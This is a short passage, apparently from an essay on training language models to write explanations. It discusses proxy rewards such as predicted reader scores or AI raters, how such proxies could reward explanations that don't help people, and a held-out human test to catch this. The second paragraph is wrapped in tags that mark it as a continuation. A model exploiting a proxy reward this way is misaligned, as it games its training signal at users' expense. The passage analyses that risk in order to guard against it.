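The safeguards make the training signal slow and expensive to collect. Training takes far more judgments than researchers could get from readers who come back a week later, so developers would probably train a model to predict the readers' scores, or use language models as the readers. Either would be a new proxy, and it could reward explanations that don't help people, since explanations helped language models far more than they helped people in Hong and Roth's study.

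Developers could therefore reserve a test on real people that is not used in training. If predicted scores kept rising while scores on the reserved test stalled, they would know to stop. The test would lose its value if they tried many versions of a model and released the one that scored best on it, because they would then be selecting for that test too.
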